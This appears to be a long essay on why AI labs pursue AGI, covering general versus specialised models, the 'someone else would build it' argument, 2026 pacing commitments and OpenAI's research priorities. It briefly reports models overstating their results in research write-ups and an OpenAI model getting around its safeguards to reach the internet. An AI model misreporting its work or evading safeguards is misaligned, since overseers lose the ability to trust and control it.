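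The problems change each year, so these scores don't measure progress exactly. The jump from 2024 to 2025 is still striking, because the general models did better without a formal language or human translators. All three series show that general models can overtake specialised ones. But in each, the general system was newer or had more resources, so the results don't show what a specialised system could do with the same money and technology. Companies have less reason to find out when one general model can earn money in so many fields.

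### Research without a clear score

A contest problem has a right answer, but researchers often have to decide what counts as progress and whether they have achieved it. Epoch AI tested two models on this kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people, which the models had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

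Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method. This is a surprisingly poor result for the kind of system that was solving famous problems in mathematics. The final result could be scored, but testing each idea required an expensive experiment, so the models couldn't check thousands of guesses as quickly as they can check steps in a proof.

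A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Running an experiment and judging what it shows seem to be different skills.

These tests don't support the case for specialised systems either, because no specialised system invents training methods and writes papers about them. The tests show that a system can be general enough to attempt a task and still do it badly. They also cover only a few questions in AI research, so they don't reliably predict how a model would do in chemistry.

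A discovery in biology is harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

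Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read those conversations. If both accounts are true, a general system took 21 hours to find something that experts also thought worth finding, though perhaps with a lot of human help. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out will require laboratory work.

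### Matching the system to the problem

Specialised systems are the better choice when people have plenty of data and a clear measure of success, as they do for protein shapes, storm tracks and headlines. General models may catch up on some of these tasks, as they did in contest mathematics, but people have little reason to wait for them when a specialised system already works. The data also need to include enough cases like the ones that matter, since AlphaFold 3 had trouble with unfamiliar molecules and Google's weather model had trouble with the strongest storms.

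A general system has an advantage when nobody can collect examples of the answer or say in advance which knowledge will be needed. Open problems in mathematics are like this, although the AI that solves them may only need to be general within mathematics. Finding the cause of Alzheimer's would probably require knowledge from several fields, and if each field had its own model, something would still have to decide what to ask each one and how to combine their answers.

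General systems have a better record on problems of this kind when they can check their work easily. A proof checker can reject a bad argument in seconds, while an experiment on a new training method costs money and a study of Alzheimer's can take years. This makes the labs' promises about medicine harder to fulfill, because the problems that most need a general system are often those where its mistakes are hardest to detect.

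The evidence is also stronger for building general models than for building AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that still could not match people across most kinds of mental work, and those results didn't require a system that chose its own goals. A broad model that can use specialised tools and have people check its work may be general enough for many problems.

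## Whether someone else would build it anyway

A company could decide that a broad model with good tools is general enough and stop there. The usual reply is that stopping would achieve nothing, because "if we do not build it, someone else will". The claim that AGI is inevitable and the claim that rivals leave no choice both depend on this replaceability argument. Amodei used a version of it in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

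The possibility that someone else would build AGI anyway is a good reason for a company to build it only if the other developer would do so fairly soon and with worse results. If nobody else would build it, the company would prevent AGI by stopping. If someone else would build it ten years later, stopping would delay it by ten years. If someone else would build it just as soon and just as well, it makes no difference whether the company takes part.

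The argument that someone else would build AGI anyway can hold for each lab without holding for all of them together. Suppose five labs could build AGI, and each truthfully says that the other four would do it anyway. No lab can prevent AGI by stopping alone, but all five could prevent it by stopping together. A government that can regulate all five therefore can't use the argument, unless it is worried about labs abroad.

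### Inventions that arrived twice

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, base part of their case for inevitability on inventions that two people made at almost the same time. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month.

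If Bell, Hall or von Ohain had given up, someone else would soon have produced the same invention. How soon depends on what counts as the invention. Von Ohain and Whittle first ran their jet engines on the ground one month apart, but von Ohain's flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941, nearly two years later. Even a lead of that size isn't always decisive, since Nazi Germany flew a jet first and still lost the war.

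Nobody was trying to stop these inventions, so they are weak evidence about whether people could stop one. They were also cheap to develop. Hall worked in a woodshed, and anyone with some training and a good idea could have tried the same thing. A frontier lab spends billions of dollars, so far fewer people could replace it.

GPT-4 is a closer comparison. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That gap is short, but it doesn't show how long someone else would have taken to build it without OpenAI, especially if Gwern is right that Google could have built something like GPT-3 but lacked the conviction to try.

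### The bomb and the cipher

Nuclear weapons were expensive from the start, and governments tried to limit them. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own four years later. The scientists who urged the American government to begin had been afraid of Germany, whose programme never came close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. Another country did build the bomb, as the replaceability argument predicted, but it was not the country the scientists had feared, and it took longer than they had expected.

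Barnett and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a technology that people could not hold back. That is true of its invention but less so of its spread. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them.

In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption by classifying it as a munition and promoting a chip with a built-in back door. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and so does copying an AI model once its developer has published its parameters, but somebody has to train the next model on a huge number of chips.

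### Technologies people held back

The best-known counterexample is human cloning, which nobody is known to have done even though it has probably been possible for decades. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, lists many more in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments, then resumed them under agreed rules. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of twin girls.

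Grace finds human gene editing especially striking because countries have mostly refrained from it without a treaty, even though it might make them more competitive. The researchers who paused genetic engineering wanted time to agree on precautions and then continue, which is closer to what AI companies now call pacing.

Barnett and colleagues argue that several countries have restricted nuclear power because it has close substitutes, such as coal and gas. For cloning, they write that even if it worked, it would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Both explanations are plausible, but Barnett and colleagues use the second only where the first doesn't obviously apply, which is a reason to suspect that they fitted the rule to the examples.

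We can check by applying both conditions to cases that their essay doesn't discuss. The last two rows of this table are such cases.

| Technology | Close substitute? | Quick, large advantage for the adopter? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Several countries restricted it |
| Human cloning | Arguably | No | No known case |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Nine countries have them |
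| Strong encryption | No | Yes | Restrictions collapsed |
| Strep A vaccines | Partly, since antibiotics treat the infection | No | About three decades without human trials |
| Cooling the planet with reflective particles | No | Quick, but other countries share the benefit | No country has done it on a large scale |

The rule about substitutes fits the new cases poorly. Antibiotics are not a very close substitute for a vaccine if half a million people still die each year, and nothing else could cool the planet as quickly. The rule about advantages fits better, but only if it counts just the gains an adopter makes at the expense of others, since a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals.

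The "no close substitute" rule was probably fitted to nuclear power. It seems more believable that people rarely give up a technology that quickly puts its owner far ahead of everyone else. AGI seems to fit this broader pattern well, which is a problem for supporters of restraint. But six cases are very few, and knowing what happened to a technology makes it easy to classify it in a way that fits the pattern. A fairer test would be to have people classify many technologies without knowing the outcomes.

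Even a perfect rule of this kind would predict only whether anyone ever builds AGI. A company deciding whether to stop also needs to know how long someone else would take to build it.

### How far behind the others are

We can partly measure this for AI. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place in October 2026, with Google's best model three points behind. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so three points is two or three months of progress.

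Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November, five points above the old record, or about four months of progress. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had roughly tied it. If one leading lab had dropped out that autumn, the others would probably have reached the same level within weeks or a few months.

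The gaps are larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

| Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Closed models | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model at cybersecurity, October 2026 | Closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

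The average for open-weight models and the comparison between countries come from Epoch AI, which also found that US companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a very different impression. It reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index puts the difference in performance at 2.7%. Both figures could be right, because when models are close to full marks on a test, many months of progress may add only a few points. The gap in months is more useful for the replaceability argument.

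Few companies could take the lead, because the leading labs now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The other possible builders are therefore a handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones with far less hardware. Regulators can identify all of them, which nobody could have done with the potential inventors of the telephone.

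### From a gap to a delay

If American labs with a seven-month lead stopped, AGI might be delayed by more than seven months, because the followers might slow down. They learn from the leaders which methods work, and some train their models on the leaders' outputs.

Suppose the leader would build AGI in *T* months. The follower is *g* months behind and, once the leader stops, advances at *r* times its old speed. AGI then arrives later by

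*(T + g) / r − T*

If American labs were two years away from AGI and Chinese labs were seven months behind them, the delay would be:

| Chinese labs' speed after American labs stop | Delay |
|---|---|
| 25% faster | About 1 month |
| Unchanged | 7 months |
| 25% slower | About 17 months |
| Half as fast | 38 months |

The speed of the labs that keep working matters much more than the gap. Those labs could speed up if customers and researchers moved to them from a lab that stopped. This is more likely when a single American lab stops, because its staff can easily join a rival nearby.

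Recent US policy may slow Chinese AI development. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in other countries to use Nvidia's advanced chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence for such chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). If Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, lost access to these rented chips entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

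If each release were as big an improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed, as in the last row of the table. But this is one company's expectation about the worst case, and smuggling would reduce the effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

The strength of the replaceability argument therefore depends on who makes it. It is strong for one American lab, since others would reach the same point within months. It is weaker for all the American labs together, because if they all stopped, the delay could be anything from a month to several years. It is weakest for the US government, which can slow American labs and restrict the chips that Chinese labs depend on.

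### What China is trying to do

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagrees because he is sure that China won't pause. Neither government has tested his prediction about what China would do if the United States stopped first.

Chinese companies now seem to follow a somewhat different strategy from the American labs. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors. Wide use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The commission treats this as an alternative path to leadership in AI. A country could lead in this sense if its models were used in factories and offices everywhere, even if it wasn't the first to build AGI.

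But Chinese labs may not have chosen this path freely. According to DW, they turned to "good enough" models because of US limits on chips. A lab that wanted AGI above all might do the same if it couldn't get the hardware. DeepSeek, after all, says it wants to explore the essence of AGI.

Chinese officials have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. In November 2026, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning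 agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

China might still not pause, because a government can fear losing control of AI and race anyway, as several American companies do. But the essay makes it harder to say that Chinese leaders don't care about the danger. Amodei also praises the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline would be pointless if neither side expected the other to cooperate on anything.

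### Whether the replacement would be worse

Amodei's argument is strongest when the alternative builder is an authoritarian government, which could use AGI to watch and control its own people or to threaten others. It is weaker for the danger that AI escapes human control, because it matters much less who built a system if nobody can control it. Someone who worries mainly about dictators therefore has more reason to race than someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

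The case is harder to make between American companies. In September Amodei warned readers not to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He said Anthropic's were less severe, so the labs may differ somewhat. But if every lab has the same kind of problem, replacing one with another changes less than the new lab's founders might hope.

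A new lab also adds to the competition. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even the best of those practices are inadequate. The race model supports his concern about competition, since adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely.

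### Asking someone else to slow them down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the automation of AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this research. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

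This supports the competition account, because the people inside the race say they are trapped in it. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more influence than almost anyone over how fast their companies move. People who wanted to keep building might also say they were trapped, since that blames others for the pace. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, points out that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

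The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A public letter signed by a rival's chief scientist is at least some evidence that the rival might hold back, which the worried lab in the two-lab game lacked. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

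Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. The first step, and the only one Anthropic committed to, is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though Amodei says some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

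Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he says, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make AI safer.

Altman was moving in a similar direction. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says he told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Because that offer depends on other labs slowing down too, a company can make it sincerely and never have to act on it.

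### The accord and the November proposals

On 29 September President Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The companies endorsed four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

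The accord is about checking AI systems rather than slowing their development. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to consider the matter largely settled.

On 30 November, both leading labs returned to the subject. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment, and said that no incident had caused the delay. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work.

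Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which is right for a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But six weeks is only about a tenth of the year that he thinks could make a big difference.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had called for 60 days. Presumably he thinks Anthropic can safely wait two weeks alone, but that waiting 60 days would be safe for its business only if a law required it.

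Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

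To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text that is closely related to the prediction error that falls with scaling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that the proposal had no initial limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The two labs were now debating how to measure a limit, which was further than they had got in July.

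### Words and commitments

A commitment is binding if somebody can make the company pay for breaking it. Very few of the steps in 2026 meet this standard.

| Step | In effect by early December 2026? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No, it is a request | Nobody |
| OpenAI's September pause in training | It took place | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Yes | Mainly Anthropic |
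| White House accord | Signed | Nobody |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Yes | Only Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | No | Nobody |
| US chip rule | Yes | The US government |

The only measure here with the force of law slows down Chinese companies.

The strict view that no company's decision changes when AGI is built looks wrong, and voluntary delays are evidence against it. OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them commercially. If rivals left a company no choice, neither lab would have delayed anything.

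A weaker version of the argument, that competition lets a lab wait for weeks but not for years, could still be true and is consistent with the pauses so far. The pauses may also have set the companies back less than they feared, since OpenAI released a model that put it level with Anthropic again by mid-November. But OpenAI could have trained that model before the pause, so this is only weak evidence that a lab can stop and catch up.

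Critics object to the proposals from opposite directions. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that hold back its competitors. Karpf shares that suspicion but concludes that the government should be tougher on the industry. He doubts that the outside evaluators will achieve much. He argues that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that without a legal requirement the evaluators will depend on the company they are supposed to check.

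Anthropic has since answered part of this objection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that six METR employees now have this access and that it can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. That makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to break its promises, but no law requires the arrangement, so Karpf's main point still stands.

Bessent's objection is the hardest for the companies to answer, because they have made the same argument themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei reconciles that argument with his call to slow down by saying that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the government has other ways to restrain China. A lead of about seven months allows for a six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two Amodei would like, unless chip controls work or China slows down too.

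The next test of whether a company can choose to stop is in January. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a rival has taken a clear lead by then and Anthropic still waits, its decision will be better evidence than any essay arguing that companies can stop.

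## How each motive shapes what the labs research

Anthropic's decision in January concerns one generation of models, but every lab constantly decides which projects get its researchers and chips. Those decisions are useful evidence about motives, because giving more to one project leaves less for the others, and each reason for building AGI would lead a lab to divide these resources differently.

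| Motive | What a lab would put first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving specific problems | Science models and partnerships with laboratories | Dropping science projects to free people for other work |
| Efficiency | One model for all products, and cheaper answers | Paying for a far more expensive model when the old one does most jobs well enough |
| Technical inevitability | Computing power over new ideas | Large budgets for teaching particular skills |
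| Competition | Automating AI research before rivals do | Long projects that do nothing to keep the lab at the frontier |
| Profit | Coding and office work | Turning away paying customers to leave room for research |

Technical inevitability is a belief about how to build AGI, not a reason to want it, so a lab can hold it alongside any motive. A lab that wants to cure diseases and a lab that wants to make money will both buy more chips if they think scaling works.

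### OpenAI's turn to scaling

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explained how OpenAI chooses its research. Around 2017 the company had several quite different projects, including robotics, programs that learned by playing against themselves, and the work on neural networks for modelling language that led to GPT. OpenAI found that more computing power steadily improved results across these projects. It then looked for far more computing power than it had planned to use, and increasingly concentrated on "a small number of very scalable directions".

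Pachocki regards most new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and says progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. Someone who believes in technical inevitability would say roughly the same. But he also says OpenAI chose to scale because it seemed the only way to be at the frontier. OpenAI wanted to be at the frontier, and its belief about scaling determined how it tried to get there.

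The growth in OpenAI's computing power fits his account. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. A lab with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

Labs spend a minority of their research computing budgets on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Final runs took 22.6% of spending at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. They probably account for a larger share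 of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Labs test ideas by running experiments, and those experiments need chips, so it is hard to tell a bet on computing power from a bet on ideas.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which is slight evidence that faith in scaling is not the company's only motive. Epoch AI thinks that using more would have taken extra time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. A company guided only by faith in scaling would have waited. The labs' large purchases of reinforcement learning tasks also suggest that they have other motives, since a lab that expected every skill to emerge by itself would not pay for tasks that teach a model to use Excel.

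### Mathematics or AI research

In his essay, Pachocki says he believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but it does not prioritise this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research urgent. He says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

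A lab that mainly wanted to solve specific problems would find mathematics very attractive, because a computer can check a proof and many famous problems remain unsolved. OpenAI hasn't abandoned the subject, and published its Navier–Stokes solution two days after the essay. Apparently a lab can get remarkable results in mathematics without making it a priority. But when OpenAI had to choose, it prioritized the work that would help it keep up with its rivals.

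A lab might also choose to automate AI research because it believes this is the quickest way to prove theorems and cure diseases. That would follow if AI that improves AI will soon be better at mathematics than any model trained for mathematics today, and I. J. Good would probably have approved of the choice for this reason. A lab that believed this would have the same budget as one that only feared falling behind, but the two would behave differently if every rival slowed down. The lab that followed Good would carry on, while the lab that feared its rivals could go back to mathematics.

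In June, Altman and Pachocki listed OpenAI's three priorities without ranking them by urgency: an automated AI researcher, faster scientific and economic progress, and a personal AGI for everyone. Pachocki now calls the first "by far the most urgent". That priority includes working with the automated researcher on alignment and finding ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. He apparently thinks cures and economic growth can wait a few years, though they make up much of the public case for AGI.

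OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, so even a lab that cared only about safety might build one, which makes the decision to build one harder to interpret. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls part of Pachocki's case circular because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The case is not completely circular, since a defender with a head start could fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But the argument gives every lab a reason to hurry, including the ones that others are trying to defend against.

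### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, Pachocki presented a plan to build a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reported. OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day as Pachocki's essay. The company means that people can give the system a clearly specified piece of research and supervise it, even if the work would take a skilled researcher several days.

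By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and more than $1.75 million.

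OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures effort, although Kahn describes it as research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a pointless experiment adds a full day to the total. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as these numbers, because the tasks agents do badly become the new bottleneck, and computing power may become one too. Each researcher is also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers have many more chips than they did then.

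People still do much of the important work. Over the previous six months, they had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks that take days presumably need more help. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's claim to have met its goal of building an AI research intern seems reasonable, since interns also need supervision, although OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The step from intern to researcher looks much bigger. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method without a well-defined task, GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short of the human method.

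### The end of Sora

OpenAI has also closed projects to make room for its priorities. On 24 March 2026 it announced it would shut down Sora, its video generator. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, and that OpenAI had already moved its computing resources to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud.

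The closure also ended a deal in which Disney was going to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in videos. The investment would have covered Sora's losses for nearly three years at that rate, so OpenAI seems to have lacked chips more than money. This fits Axios' report that all the frontier labs were short of processing power.

A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* notes that her title has since changed from head of applications to AGI deployment. The change shows how easily a company can apply the term "AGI" to selling software.

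Profit and competition both explain why OpenAI ended Sora, an app that lost money and used chips OpenAI needed to compete with Anthropic and Google. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in the same month to merge ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its browser into one app. Efficiency explains this decision, but one app can use many models, so the merger is better evidence that OpenAI wants one product than that it wants one model.

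OpenAI kept Sora's researchers and asked them to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. This work is unlikely to earn much soon, which suggests OpenAI has some interest in general ability beyond what customers will pay for now.

OpenAI may have been less patient with science. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora and Loses Two Leaders in Push Toward Enterprise*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI was folding its internal science team into other units. That would be evidence against the wish to solve specific problems as a motive for its research, though the scientists may be doing similar work under a different manager. OpenAI's nonprofit had committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI, but funding medical research is different from developing the lab's own models for medicine.

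By contrast, MiniMax kept its Hailuo video models, which brought in 32.7% of its revenue in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that one of them accounted for about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs that year, though the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million for that model. Still, the two companies kept or dropped video according to whether customers paid for it, as we would expect if they were seeking profit.

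### Chips for research or for customers

A lab that is short of chips has to divide them between research and answering customers' queries. In 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development and, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on answering queries. The two were roughly equal in 2025 because customers were using its models much more. Epoch AI reports that research spending was also projected to rise, to about $9 billion. At Anthropic, research and training took about 60% of the computing budget in 2025.

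A company that wanted the largest possible profit this year would sell more of that computing power, so these budgets are evidence against short-term profit as the main motive. They are consistent with seeking much larger profits later, a goal investors have been willing to fund.

In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Researchers suddenly couldn't use as many chips for their first choice. During the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

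Any motive would lead a lab to keep expensive chips in use, so this episode is weak evidence of why OpenAI builds AI. It does suggest that restricting one model mostly changes what a lab works on. Anyone who wants to pace AI development would also have to decide how labs may use the freed chips.

### What other labs choose

Of the large labs, Google DeepMind comes closest to doing the research you would expect from a company that wants to solve specific problems. It still builds specialised science models, including ones that forecast cyclones and propose new materials, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs works on drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis.

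Scientific models like AlphaFold may be a small part of what DeepMind does. They take very little computation compared with a large language model, so a lab can build many of them without giving up much of its general work. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used nearly as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and most of that presumably went to general models such as Gemini. DeepMind also belongs to a company with a huge advertising business, and OpenAI might keep more science projects if it had such a business too.

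Anthropic has concentrated on coding. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work changed. At first people wrote the code themselves, then chatbots supplied short pieces, and from 2025 agents could write entire files. The next step would be for AI to develop its own successor. Mowshowitz thinks this is the core of the company's business plan.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, however, Anthropic thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of developing new models. If Mowshowitz reads the later filing correctly, the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it goes further than that outcome. It may have changed its mind before the filing. Other organisations are also working on self-improving AI, including the Japanese company Sakana AI, which has set up a laboratory for it.

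Some companies say they want something different. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and work on problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. A few months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had promised that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" to help people pursue their own aims, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by Meta researchers, proposes that people and AI do AI research together, instead of leaving AI to improve itself.

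These alternatives differ more in how people would use the AI than in what the companies have to build. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's superintelligence lab was using the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so it was still trying to build a frontier model.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with the other labs about the technology. He doubts that language models can ever reach human-level intelligence, and co-founded AMI Labs to build "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. A different opinion about what will work, or curiosity, explains this research better than faith in scaling or a wish for quick profits.

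### Why coding is weak evidence

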